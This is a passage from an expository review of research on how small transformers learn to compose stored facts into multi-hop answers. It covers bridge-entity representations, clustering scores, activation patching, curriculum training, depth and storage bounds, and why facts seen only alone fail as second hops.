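If the model has a single representation of Michelle as a bridge, "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" should produce similar states at "wife" and "mother". Ye and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For each bridge entity, they collected the layer-5 states from many questions and calculated two scores:

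- ID Cohesion is the average similarity between the states that in-distribution facts produce and the mean of those states.
- OOD Alignment is the average similarity between the states that out-of-distribution facts produce and that same in-distribution mean.

During memorisation, the states for a given bridge were scattered. ID Cohesion then rose together with accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions. OOD Alignment rose later, together with accuracy on questions whose first hop was out-of-distribution. So when the lens could identify 92.1% of the in-distribution bridges, the model did not yet have a common representation for each of them. The lens may not reveal this because it shows only the highest-scoring token, which can be the same for very different vectors.

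The third phase is much slower than the second. In the run that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes, the model was answering unseen in-distribution questions by step 100,000. After 3.5 million steps, its accuracy on questions with an out-of-distribution first hop was over 80% but still not perfect. Wang and colleagues didn't test such questions, so they couldn't have seen this phase. Neither study found a similar phase for questions with an out-of-distribution second hop, which the models never learned to answer.

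Chang and colleagues found similar clusters using their own score. When a model could answer unseen questions, inputs that led to the same intermediate result produced tightly grouped hidden states. The grouping was tighter for questions where the training data contained more evidence that two inputs were interchangeable, and absent where the data contained no such evidence. Patching confirmed that the model used the grouped states to produce its answers.

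### Why clustering is not enough

Ye and colleagues argue that clustering is necessary for composition but not sufficient. The model must represent Michelle consistently, and its later layers must also learn to produce 1964 from that representation. In the small model, ID Cohesion and accuracy rose together, so the data can't show which ability was limiting the model.

They could separate clustering from accuracy in a larger model. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the same data, the representations clustered early but accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions lagged behind. Learning the second lookup seems to have been the bottleneck. They also cite chains of three facts as a case where clustering comes first, but in their detailed results they describe clustering and accuracy as rising together there. The larger model is therefore their only clear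 example of clustering coming first.

Another result from the small model points to the second lookup. Ye and colleagues found that, at a checkpoint early in the second phase, the model answered unseen questions more accurately the more often training had used their second fact as a second hop. The later layers therefore seem to learn the second lookup fact by fact, starting with those used most often as a second hop, rather than as one general rule that applies to every fact.

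The third phase is the opposite case. By then the later layers can already carry out the second lookup for in-distribution facts, but the model still lacks a first lookup that turns an out-of-distribution fact into the same representation of the bridge. If clustering is all that is missing, accuracy should follow OOD Alignment closely, and it did. In the larger model both were unstable and their fluctuations matched, which is more convincing than two curves that both happen to rise over a long training run.

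The evidence that clustering is necessary for composition is weaker than the evidence that it isn't sufficient, because Ye and colleagues didn't break up the clusters in a trained model to see whether composition failed. Cosine similarity is also an imperfect measure, since two states could differ a lot in ways that later layers ignore, or slightly in a way that changes the answer. The better test is whether later layers treat the states as interchangeable.

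### Replacing a bridge with itself

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a test of this kind. For example, it replaces the layer-5 state at "wife" in "Barack's wife was born in" with the state at "mother" from the single fact "Malia's mother is Michelle". Both states stand for Michelle, so the answer should still be 1964. In the patching of Ye and colleagues, the inserted bridge is instead supposed to change the answer.

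If the later layers don't use the state at "wife", replacing it leaves the answer unchanged, so an unchanged answer alone can't show that the model used the replacement. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real risk early in training, when replacing that state has little effect. The experiment therefore included a second replacement, in which the state at "born in" came from a question with a different answer. The original answer could not already be stored there, so the model could produce 1964 only by using the inserted representation of Michelle. In a separate control, replacing the bridge state with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the model needed it.

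With these precautions, success was low early in training for replacements from both in-distribution and out-of-distribution facts. Success with in-distribution replacements rose first, along with accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions. Success with out-of-distribution replacements rose later, along with accuracy on questions with an out-of-distribution first hop. The similarity scores showed the same order, but this test measures whether the model gets the right answer rather than how similar the vectors are.

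Early in training, an in-distribution replacement can fail either because the two representations of Michelle differ or because the later layers can't use any representation of her. Once in-distribution replacements succeed, the later layers can use such a representation for those questions. An out-of-distribution replacement that still fails at that point must fail because its representation doesn't match. The gap between the two curves is therefore less ambiguous evidence about representation than either curve alone.

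Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, ran a similar replacement on ten-hop chains in a finished model that reuses its layers. They swapped only the part of the state that represented the current entity, and the model still gave the original answer in over 99.5% of cases. This extends the finding about interchangeable bridges to much longer chains, but because the model was already trained, it doesn't show when the bridges become interchangeable.

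### Readable, consistent, used

These experiments track three different events: the bridge becomes readable at the first relation, its representation becomes the same across contexts, and the later layers learn to use it. Much of the apparent disagreement about which hop comes first arises because each test responds to a different combination of these events.

| Test | Does success require a consistent representation? | Does success require later layers to use it? |
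|---|---|---|
| Reading the bridge with the logit lens | no | no |
| ID Cohesion and OOD Alignment | yes | no |
| Wang and colleagues' patching at the first relation | no | yes |
| Moving a bridge into a different question | yes | yes |
| Replacing a bridge with the same bridge from another fact | yes | yes |

Wang and colleagues found a long gap between the bridge becoming readable and being used. The second lookup may not account for the whole gap, because they did not measure consistency, and Ye and colleagues' similarity scores show that the first lookup was still changing during the same period. For in-distribution facts in small models, the evidence suggests that the bridge becomes readable first, and that consistency and use then develop together. In the one larger model, consistency came before use.

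For a chain that starts with an out-of-distribution fact, the later layers learn the second lookup from other chains in the second phase, and a first lookup whose output they can use forms last. This is the reverse of the order in the usual account. The order of formation therefore depends on which facts the training chains contain, as well as on which lookup the model carries out first.

Consistency and use develop together in small models, which is not surprising. Later layers can't learn a general second lookup if the bridge is represented differently in every question, and two-hop training does little to make the representation consistent until later layers start using it. This mutual dependence fits the earlier analogy with Gning and Dohmatob's model.

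## Whether the hops must be learned together

The mutual dependence between the two lookups may also explain why composition arrives so late. The argument has three premises:

1. A second lookup doesn't lower the loss until the layers below it supply a bridge that it can use.
2. A bridge doesn't lower the loss until a second lookup uses it.
3. Memorising the answers lowers the loss without either lookup.

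If all three premises hold, training rewards neither half of the circuit by itself, so the circuit can form only through small changes to both halves at once. The premises are roughly true of two-hop questions alone, but most training sets also contain single facts or shorter chains, which can reward one half before the other exists.

### Where the error signal comes from

Treat each relation as a function, so that the answer to a two-hop question about an entity e is r₂(r₁(e)). Suppose that f(e, r₁) is the hidden state that should represent the bridge, that g turns this state and the second relation into a score for each possible answer, and that m adds the scores of memorised answers. The model's scores are then

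s = m(e, r₁, r₂) + g(f(e, r₁), r₂).

Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss. As Zhang and Chen write it, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is q − y, where q is the predicted probability of each answer and y is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The chain rule then gives an error signal for each half:

- Second lookup: (q − y) × (effect of g's weights on the scores)
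- First lookup: (q − y) × (effect of the bridge state on the scores) × (effect of f's weights on the bridge state)

The factor q − y shrinks towards zero as m fits the training answers, so memorisation weakens both signals. If g doesn't use the bridge state, that state doesn't affect the scores, so two-hop questions don't improve the first lookup. The second lookup gets a signal whatever the bridge state contains. But if "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" produce unrelated states for Michelle, g has to learn her year of birth separately for each phrase, which is also memorisation.

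A real transformer doesn't divide this neatly, and with random starting weights none of these factors is exactly zero. The equations therefore predict slow learning rather than no learning.

They also leave out the atomic facts. "Barack's wife is Michelle" gives f its own error signal, which acts on the same state that the two-hop question uses because the two share a prefix. A bridge therefore lowers the total loss before any second lookup exists. In an ordinary transformer, atomic facts don't train the second lookup directly. In "Michelle was born in 1964", Michelle enters as a token at the bottom of the stack, whereas the second lookup has to start from a hidden state partway up.

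Other targets in the text can also interfere. In a sentence like "Barack's wife's birth year is 1964", a model that learns to predict every token has to predict "birth year" after "Barack's wife's", where the circuit needs "Michelle". Zhang and Chen tested this in a model that applies its layers twice, using its prediction at that point in the first pass as the bridge for the second. Its accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions was 2–4%. When they removed that target and kept the others, accuracy rose to 99–100% in all four runs. The effect is so large because this design depends on that prediction, but the result shows that a circuit can fail to form for reasons other than a lack of reward for its two halves.

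### Training without the single facts

If atomic facts are what reward the model for representing the bridge, removing them should make the two hops much more dependent on each other. Ye and colleagues compared a model trained only on two-hop examples with one that also had the in-distribution facts. They excluded the out-of-distribution facts from both runs to keep the comparison fair. Both models learned to answer unseen in-distribution questions, but the one without atomic facts did so considerably later, so a separate reward for the bridge speeds up composition but isn't required for it.

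Two-hop examples probably help the circuit start to form by showing that phrases such as "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" are interchangeable. This favors a consistent bridge state during training, even if no example names the bridge.

Ye and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the way atomic facts constrain the bridge state. If the model has to produce "Michelle" after "Barack's wife", the state there must lie in a region from which the rest of the network can recover her name. Two-hop training then only has to refine states within that region.

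This would also explain why their model recovered held-out atomic facts just as it learned to answer unseen two-hop questions. According to Ye and colleagues, two-hop training moves the model's state after "Barack's wife" into the region that other single facts about Michelle, such as "Malia's mother is Michelle", have already made readable. If so, training on whole chains teaches the model first-hop facts that no training sentence states, and the model doesn't simply finish learning the first lookup before adding the second.

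In-distribution atomic facts seem to have another role that two-hop examples can't fill. When Ye and colleagues trained a model only on two-hop examples and out-of-distribution facts, its accuracy on questions that began with an out-of-distribution fact stayed near chance. The model had learned those facts and how to compose others, but it apparently hadn't linked the facts to that ability.

### Two, three and four hops

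If the parts of a circuit depend on one another, a longer chain should be harder to learn, because more parts have to work before any of them helps. Yao, Du and colleagues tested chains of two, three and four facts in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025). They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model from scratch on facts about invented people and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?"

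The larger dataset has 500 people, in five tiers of 100, and 20 relations, each of which links a person to someone in the next tier up. All questions start from the bottom tier, so a given fact always occupies the same place in a chain. The model therefore never needs a second copy of a fact for a different hop, which removes one of the obstacles in the random-graph task. The smaller dataset has 250 people and 10 relations. Both training sets contain every individual fact and a random sample of the questions.

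The word order also differs from the random-graph task. The question names the relations first and Jennifer last, while the single fact reads "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The question and the fact share no useful prefix, so learning the fact doesn't directly train a state that the question uses.

Yao and colleagues started with 20,000 two-hop questions in the larger dataset and 4,000 in the smaller one, which gave nearly perfect accuracy on unseen questions. For longer chains, they multiplied these numbers by 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 and looked for the smallest multiple that gave more than 80% accuracy. The last two columns are calculations from their figures.

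| Dataset | Hops | Training questions needed | Multiple of the two-hop number | Share of possible questions | Training questions per fact used in chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 2 | 20,000 | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| Larger | 3 | 200,000 | 10 | 25% | 33 |
| Larger | 4 | 2,000,000 | 100 | 12.5% | 250 |
| Smaller | 2 | 4,000 | 1 | 80% | 4 |
| Smaller | 3 | 20,000 | 5 | 40% | 13 |
| Smaller | 4 | 80,000 | 20 | 16% | 40 |

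The change from failure to success is sharp. In the larger dataset, accuracy on three-hop questions was 4.9% with 5 times as many training questions as for two hops, and 94.6% with 10 times as many. On four-hop questions it was 6.3% with 50 times as many and 100% with 100 times. Larger GPT-2 models, with up to 770 million parameters, needed the same multiples on the smaller dataset. A GPT-2 model pretrained on ordinary text needed the same multiples on the larger one. Yao and colleagues didn't try fewer two-hop questions, so the true increase in questions needed from two to three hops could be larger than the table shows.

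Storage requirements don't easily explain the failures. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) gives a general form of the count from the section on delayed generalisation. With N people and R relations, memorising every two-hop answer takes about NR² log N bits, whereas storing the facts once and using them twice takes about NR log N. For four hops, memorising takes about NR⁴ log N. In the failed run with 50 times the two-hop number, the model had a million answers to memorise, all of which could have been produced from 8,000 facts. Composing the facts would have saved more than 99% of the storage, but training lacked a way to reach that solution.

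These numbers also depend on how long the models were trained. Yao and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for four-hop questions in the larger dataset, while the random-graph model of Wang, Yue and colleagues needed roughly 700,000. More questions also made learning faster. With 20 times the two-hop number of questions, the three-hop model reached 100% by step 5,000, when the model with 10 times was still at about 10%. The experiments therefore measure how much data a model needs to learn composition fairly quickly, and some of the smaller training sets might have been enough with much more training.

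### One lookup after another

Yao and colleagues examined the four-hop model trained on 2 million questions. Simple classifiers could identify all the intermediate people from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, but not reliably from the state at any other token. The model apparently does all its lookups at that position, which makes sense when the starting name comes so late in the question.

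They then patched that state using questions in which only one person in the chain differed, and measured how much the probability of the right answer dropped. Changing the first intermediate person mattered most in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in higher layers still. The trained model thus does its lookups in order from lower to higher layers, much like the two-hop model in the random-graph task.

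On the smaller dataset, a model needed about one more layer than the number of hops to reach 95% accuracy. Two-hop accuracy was 31% with two layers and 96% with three. Three-hop accuracy was 55% with three layers and 100% with four, and four-hop accuracy was 83% with four layers and 95% with five.

Yao and colleagues also proved that depth must grow with the number of hops, provided that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the entity in the question:

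L ≥ k / (8pdH).

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits of precision in each number, d the length of the vectors and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof counts how much information about the relations can reach the end of the prompt:

1. The relations come before the entity, so causal masking makes the states at the relation tokens independent of the entity.
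2. Only the last four tokens can combine the entity with the relations, and they receive information about the relations only through attention. If the attention pattern is the same for every entity, this information fits into 4HL vectors, or 4LpdH bits.
3. Those bits have to identify the function that the whole chain of relations computes. Yao and colleagues construct two relations whose chains of length k compute at least (3/2)ᵏ different functions, and telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits.

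The bound follows from comparing the last two quantities. It also requires k to be at most two less than the number of entities, and it applies to the worst-case set of relations, since some sets allow shortcuts.

The theorem barely constrains models of a realistic size. For their 12-layer model, with d = 768 and H = 12, and assuming 16 bits of precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The evidence that two, three or four hops need extra layers therefore comes from the experiments.

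The assumption that attention does not depend on the entities also matters. Yao and colleagues consider it reasonable because they see no obvious way for entity-dependent attention to help, but they leave open whether the proof needs it. For a related task, *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) presents a transformer constructed to compose k steps with only log₂ k + 1 layers. Each layer joins two chains of equal length into one twice as long, using attention that depends on the results so far. The model can work on many partial chains in parallel because the prompt lists half of the mappings entry by entry. It could not do this with a question that contains only one person and four relations, because the prompt would lack those entries.

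Storage imposes a different limit. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe two ways for a k-layer transformer to answer k-hop questions about N entities and R relations in one pass. It can hold a table of all NR facts in each layer and do one lookup per layer. Or each entity's vector can hold the answers to every chain that starts there, and later layers select one. The vectors then need a length of roughly Rᵏ log N, and with 20 relations and four hops there are 160,000 chains per entity. They also proved that a transformer needs either the large layers or the long vectors, although their lower bound leaves a gap for vectors of intermediate length. Yao and colleagues' patching results look much more like a lookup in each layer than selection from a precomputed list. But the theorems concern which solutions a transformer can represent,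 and training may not find the one that needs the least storage.

### Built in turn, or short of combinations

Longer chains may need so much data for two reasons. One is that a model trained only on full chains has to learn every lookup before any of them helps. The other is that the number of relation combinations grows exponentially with chain length, so a fixed number of questions covers a smaller share of them. Yao and colleagues report evidence for both.

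Shorter questions were added to the training set in two ways. In mixed training, the model saw questions of all lengths from the start. In curriculum training, it saw only two-hop questions at first, then two- and three-hop questions, and finally all three lengths. The total number of steps was the same. The table gives the smallest multiple of the two-hop number that produced more than 80% accuracy.

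| Dataset | Hops | Full-length questions only | Mixed with shorter ones | Shorter ones first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Larger | 4 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Smaller | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Smaller | 4 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The reduction from 100 to 5 overstates the saving, because it leaves out the shorter questions. The successful curriculum used 100,000 four-hop, 100,000 three-hop and 32,000 two-hop questions, or 232,000 in total. That is still less than an eighth of the 2 million questions the model needed without a curriculum.

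Mixed training on the same 232,000 questions gave only 3.7% accuracy on unseen four-hop questions, against 100% with the curriculum. Both covered the same relation combinations, so coverage can't explain the difference. This comparison is the study's best evidence that a circuit is easier to build in stages than all at once. But the curriculum's advantage is smaller in the smaller dataset, where mixed training with 5 times the two-hop number of questions averaged 71% on four-hop questions. The standard deviation was 41 points over three runs, so at least one run had probably learned the task while another had not.

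Patching at successive checkpoints supports the same conclusion. In the model trained only on four-hop questions, the first, second and third intermediate people all began to affect the answer at around step 17,000. With the curriculum, the first began to affect the answer during training on two-hop questions, and the later ones did so as the chains grew longer.

The simultaneous appearance is weaker evidence than it looks, because patching measures only effects on the final answer. A first lookup that worked perfectly would have no effect on the answer to a four-hop question if the later lookups were missing. The lookups could therefore have formed at different times but begun to affect the answer at the same time. Reading the intermediate people from the hidden states at each checkpoint could show whether they did, but Yao and colleagues did this only for the finished model. The curriculum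 result doesn't have this problem, because the questions at each stage were short enough for the existing lookups to produce an answer. It shows that the hops don't have to form together if the model is trained on shorter questions first.

To test the effect of relation combinations, Yao and colleagues restricted which relations could appear in the first two hops of four-hop questions. With all 20 relations available, the model needed 100 times as many questions as it did for two-hop reasoning. With only one relation allowed in each of the first two hops, it needed no more than it did for two-hop reasoning. The number needed rose quickly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that the model needs so many questions mainly because of the number of relation combinations, and that the number of facts in the chain matters less.

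But the restriction also effectively shortens the chain. If the first two relations are always the same, the model can learn one direct step from the first person to the third. It can even merge this step with the third relation, which leaves a two-hop task with 40,000 possible questions, as many as in the real two-hop task. In both tasks, 20,000 training questions cover half of the possible questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model needed less data because there were fewer combinations or because there were fewer lookups to build.

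The budgets themselves are better evidence that combinations matter. Each extra hop multiplied the number of questions needed by about 10 when there were 20 relations, and by 4 or 5 when there were 10. If only the number of lookups mattered, the number of relations should make little difference. These factors are approximate because the steps between budgets are coarse. The curriculum also reduces the growth but doesn't eliminate it. With the curriculum, the larger dataset still needed twice as many questions for three hops as for two, and 5 times as many for four. So both explanations are probably partly right. A model needs to see enough combinations to learn each lookup in a general form, and it needs far fewer of them if it can learn the lookups one at a time.

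### A sudden jump when the facts are in the prompt

In these experiments, mutual dependence and memorisation both slow learning, so their effects are hard to separate. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, studied a task that a model can't memorise. Each prompt contains five chains of the form A → B, B → C, followed by the first entity of one chain, and the model has to name that chain's last entity. The entities are reassigned at random in every prompt, so memorising them doesn't help.

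A three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer learned this in two stages. In about the first 400 steps, it learned to distinguish the ends of chains from the bridges, and it guessed among the five ends. After about 800 steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to 100%. By then, the first layer copied each entity to the one it pointed to, the second used these copies to find the bridge, and the third used the bridge to find the end.

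To explain the jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the mechanism to three numbers, α, β and γ, which set how strongly each layer does its part. Leaving out constants, the attention weights are

w₁ = S(α), w₂ = S(β · w₁), w₃ = S(γ · w₁ · w₂),

where S rises from near 0 to 1, and w₃ is the attention to the right answer. If γ is zero, changing α or β has no effect on w₃. If w₁ and w₂ are small, changing γ has little effect either. When they trained this model by gradient descent, its loss hardly changed for about 1,000 steps, and then all three numbers rose together. This is the interdependence argument in its simplest form, and it produces a long plateau and a sudden jump without any memorisation.

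Accuracy rises far more gradually with stored facts than in the prompt task. One likely reason is that the prompt task needs only one general procedure, which works for every chain once the model has learned it. With stored facts, the model seems to learn the second lookup one fact at a time, so the accuracy curve may average over thousands of separate transitions. Nobody seems to have checked whether accuracy rises abruptly on questions that share the same second-hop fact.

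Guo and colleagues also found that Meta's Llama 2 7B guessed. Adding one irrelevant chain to the prompt roughly halved its probability of giving the right answer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, it also did well on prompts with four. They interpret this as a sign that the model was just short of the jump before fine-tuning, though the experiment doesn't show how its internal parts had developed by then.

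### What gradient descent provably learns

Some theoretical work describes cases where layers do learn in turn. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) found that the lower layers of a residual network first learn an approximation of the simpler part of a target function, and the higher layers then build on it. The lower and higher layers still have to train at the same time, because the higher layers may be unable to repair the lower layers' errors. A follow-up, *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), proved that joint training reduces those errors and that the lower layers need to change only slightly. In these results, the lower layers can learn the simpler signal by themselves because it is part of the network's required output. In two-hop training, only the atomic facts provide such a signal, because the final answer, "1964", doesn't contain the intermediate answer,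 Michelle.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues studied a task that applies 2k permutations of N items in a row, alternating between hidden ones, which the model has to learn, and ones given in the prompt. They proved that if all the training examples have the full length, a large class of learning methods needs a number of examples or computing steps that grows exponentially with k. These methods use only approximate averages over the data, which is a common way to model gradient descent. About kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations, so the difficulty lies in computing them from the data.

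The reason is close to the interdependence argument. Many different choices of hidden permutations give functions that agree with one another barely more often than chance, so a partly correct solution fits the data little better than a wrong one. The proof doesn't involve memorisation. But the bound describes how the difficulty grows with k and doesn't imply that a two-step chain is hard to learn.

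The amount of training required becomes polynomial when the training data include shorter chains. Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent succeeds if it trains on chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, either in that order or mixed together. The proof for mixed data relies on the fact that an untrained layer attends equally to every position, so its output contains no useful information and the gradient for the layer above is zero. Even with mixed data, each layer therefore starts to learn only after the one below it has learned its part from shorter chains.

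That appears to conflict with Yao and colleagues' larger dataset, in which mixing helped little. The proof makes several assumptions that may account for the difference. The transformer has no feed-forward layers, and the matrices that determine what attention copies are fixed in advance in a suitable pattern. The model has a separate output for each chain length, and each attention layer learns its part in a single large gradient step. Each prompt also supplies new permutations, so the model can't weaken the short chains' error signal by memorising them, as it can with stored facts. In a less restricted experiment from the same paper, a standard transformer trained on 100,000 examples learned chains of length 4 when the data also included lengths 1 and 2, but not from length 4 alone.

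In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) analysed a one-layer model that attends equally to all tokens and trains on single facts, without any two-hop examples. Their setup had one relation for each hop and many entities. They proved that the model gets every two-hop question wrong if it trains only on the two sets of facts. It gets every question right if the training data also contain examples that map each bridge to itself, such as "Michelle" → "Michelle".

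A small calculation gives the idea, though it is much simpler than their proof. Let the rows of a matrix be Barack and Michelle as inputs, and the columns Michelle and 1964 as outputs. The single facts set two of the scores to about 1:

| | Michelle | 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Barack | 1 | x |
| Michelle | y | 1 |

In this model, gradient descent favours score matrices with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. As long as xy is at most 1, the square of that norm is 4 + (x − y)², which is smallest when x = y. The identity example raises y to 1, so the solution with the smallest norm also has x = 1, which links Barack directly to 1964. Without that example, x = y = 0 gives the same minimum norm, so the single facts alone do not favour the link.

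The model that gets every question right therefore has no composition circuit. It adds up the scores from each token, and Barack's score already points to 1964, so no step retrieves Michelle and then looks up her year of birth. Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut. The shortcut also works less well as the task gets richer. GPT-2-style and newer transformers trained on the same kind of data were nearly perfect with one first-hop relation, but their accuracy fell as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights recovered much of the lost accuracy and brought the hidden state after "Barack's wife" closer to the state for "Michelle".

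## Facts seen only on their own: composition that never forms

With enough training, small transformers learn to chain in-distribution facts. But Wang and colleagues found that their models still couldn't answer questions built from two out-of-distribution facts after 2 million training steps. Accuracy on these questions was zero at every inferred-to-atomic ratio they tested.

The 3.5-million-step run in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used larger batches and made about 46,000 passes through the training set, compared with about 3,300 for Wang and colleagues. The model learned to use out-of-distribution facts as first hops but not as second hops. The length of the run makes it less likely that the model was just slow to learn the second hop, though no finite run can prove that the failure is permanent.

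### The same fact in first and second place

Out-of-distribution facts never appear in training chains as either the first or the second hop, so the model's failure to compose them doesn't show which absence is responsible. Ye and colleagues tested this by taking some in-distribution facts and removing only the training chains that used them as the second hop. For a fact such as "Malia's mother is Michelle", the model could still train on "Malia's mother was born in", which uses the fact as the first hop, but not on "Sasha's sister's mother", which uses it as the second.

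The model failed on unseen questions that needed the removed facts as second hops. It did as well as before on all other questions, including those that used the same facts as first hops. Ye and colleagues first ran this test with no standalone facts in the training data, then repeated it with all of them included, and got the same result. So a model can recite a fact and use it as a first hop but still be unable to use it as a second hop.

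Ye and colleagues call this requirement a "query-level training match". The model needs to have seen the second fact as the second hop of a training query, whatever the first hop was. It doesn't need to have seen the two facts together, since it answers unseen pairings of in-distribution facts.

The same limit applies to longer chains. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 120,000 three-hop questions and tested all seven arrangements that include an out-of-distribution fact. Accuracy improved substantially only when the first fact was out-of-distribution and the other two were in-distribution.

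Even when a fact seen only on its own comes first in the chain, success depends on the rest of the data. Ye and colleagues varied the share of facts that were in-distribution while keeping the inferred-to-atomic ratio constant. With 80% in-distribution facts, the model learned to start chains with the others. With 50% or 30%, it learned to chain only the in-distribution facts. On average, 20 facts in their graph lead to each entity, so at 80%, about 16 of the facts leading to Michelle appear in chains and four appear only alone. At 50%, there are ten of each. They think that training on the chained facts moves the others towards a common representation of Michelle, but only if the chained facts are in a clear majority. It isn't clear whether the models with fewer in-distribution facts would have succeeded with more training.

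Ye and colleagues also call the success with out-of-distribution first hops illusory, because it depends on the state that a single fact shares with a two-hop question. That seems too harsh, since their own patching shows that the model uses these bridges to produce its answers. But the dependence on a shared state does help explain why the success doesn't extend to later hops, since a two-hop question shares no such state with the second fact it uses.

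### No copy in the upper layers

Wang and colleagues explain the second-hop failure by where the finished circuit stores its facts. Their argument has five steps:

1. The lower layers retrieve the bridge, so the second lookup has to take place in the upper layers.
2. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact that only the lower layers store.
3. A copy in the lower layers is enough to complete "Michelle was born in". Training on that sentence doesn't require another copy higher up.
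4. A training chain that ends with Michelle's year of birth does require a copy in the upper layers, if the model is to answer by composition.
5. If no training chain ends with that fact, nothing rewards the model for storing it in the upper layers, and the second lookup has nothing to retrieve.

Wang and colleagues also checked that the inputs to the second lookup were present. On out-of-distribution questions, as on in-distribution ones, the layer-5 states encoded the correct bridge at the first relation and the correct second relation at the last token.

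This explanation predicts that the failure will affect individual facts, as it did when Ye and colleagues removed facts from second place. It also predicts that more training on the same data won't help, because the missing copy would not lower the loss on any training example. If the explanation is right, a model that composes should also use about twice as much storage for its facts, and putting the missing facts into the upper layers should repair the failure.

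But the model may still have a copy of a fact in its upper layers, even though step 3 shows that it doesn't need one. If the model stored single facts in random layers, many would be high enough to serve as second hops. Accuracy near chance suggests that something keeps nearly all of them from being usable in that role.

### What single facts teach the upper layers

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes that composition never forms because single-fact training doesn't train the upper layers to look up facts. When the model completes "Michelle was born in", the lower layers have already found 1964 by the time the state at "born in" reaches layer 5, so the layers above only have to convert this answer into output. In a two-hop question, those upper layers have to combine Michelle with "born in" to find the answer.

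The paper tests the idea by checking how well a single matrix W can predict the final state at the last relation from the state at the same position in an earlier layer:

h_final ≈ W · h_layer.

The matrix is fitted on some examples and tested on others. For single facts, the prediction from layer 5 was almost perfect. For two-hop questions, it was much worse at layer 5 and improved gradually in the layers above. This supports the claim that the upper layers do little more than convert the answer for single facts.

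The paper also concludes that the upper layers perform a nonlinear operation on two-hop questions, but the test is weaker evidence for that. In Wang and colleagues' model, changing the head or the first relation didn't affect the layer-5 state at the second relation. If the same is true here, that state contains no information about the bridge, so no linear or nonlinear function of it could predict the answer. The poor fit may show only that the bridge arrives later from another position.

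A second experiment shows this more directly by blocking attention in three consecutive layers at a time. For single facts, stopping "born in" from attending to "Michelle" reduced accuracy a lot when the block covered lower layers, but only slightly when it covered layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, stopping "born in" from attending to "wife", where the bridge is, had almost no effect when the block covered lower layers, but reduced accuracy nearly to zero when it covered layers 6 to 8.

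The two explanations are compatible. Wang and colleagues identify the lack of a copy of the fact in the model's upper layers, and the newer account explains why training on the fact alone doesn't put a usable copy there. The upper layers lack the content of particular facts in a form that a bridge can retrieve. The newer account sometimes describes the missing element as an ability to reason over representations, but that can't be a general skill, because the same layers handle in-distribution second hops perfectly.

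The explanations could differ for facts that the model looks up late. Kohli and colleagues could read out-of-distribution bridges only from layer 7 in their standard transformer, so its upper layers may have helped retrieve those facts. If such a fact still fails as a second hop, storing it in a high enough layer isn't sufficient, and the lookup must also respond to a bridge that arrives from an earlier position. Testing the linear fit separately on out-of-distribution facts would help, because 95% of the single facts in the random-graph data are in-distribution and could dominate the average.

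### Putting the missing facts in

Under both explanations, training the upper layers directly on the missing facts should repair the failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports such an experiment on the model from its 3.5-million-step run. The researchers collected layer-5 states that represented each entity as a bridge and each relation as a second relation. For every out-of-distribution fact, such as "Michelle was born in 1964", they fed the states for "Michelle" and "born in" into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output "1964". They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities.

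After 7,750 further steps of training on single facts only, accuracy had risen substantially on questions with an out-of-distribution second hop, whether or not the first hop was also out-of-distribution. The model had not seen any of these chains. This is the best evidence for the storage explanation, because the failure largely goes away when the extra training supplies what the model lacks under that explanation.

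The form in which the upper layers receive the facts also matters. In another experiment, the researchers trained the upper four layers throughout on all the single facts, feeding them the vectors that normally enter at the bottom of the model. The table gives approximate figures for this experiment, standard training, and a variant that trained the lower and upper halves separately on single facts.

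| Training | Only the second hop out-of-distribution | Only the first hop out-of-distribution | Both out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | over 80% | 0% |
| Single facts also fed to the upper half | nearly 100% | 6% | 4% |
| Each half trained separately on single facts | high | 25% | 15% |

The extra training repaired the second hop but damaged the first. The researchers attribute the damage to interference between two ways of training the model on the same facts, which would explain why separating the two ways helped. Questions with two out-of-distribution facts need both hops to work, so the model still failed on them when the first hop failed.

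### Estimating the number of copies

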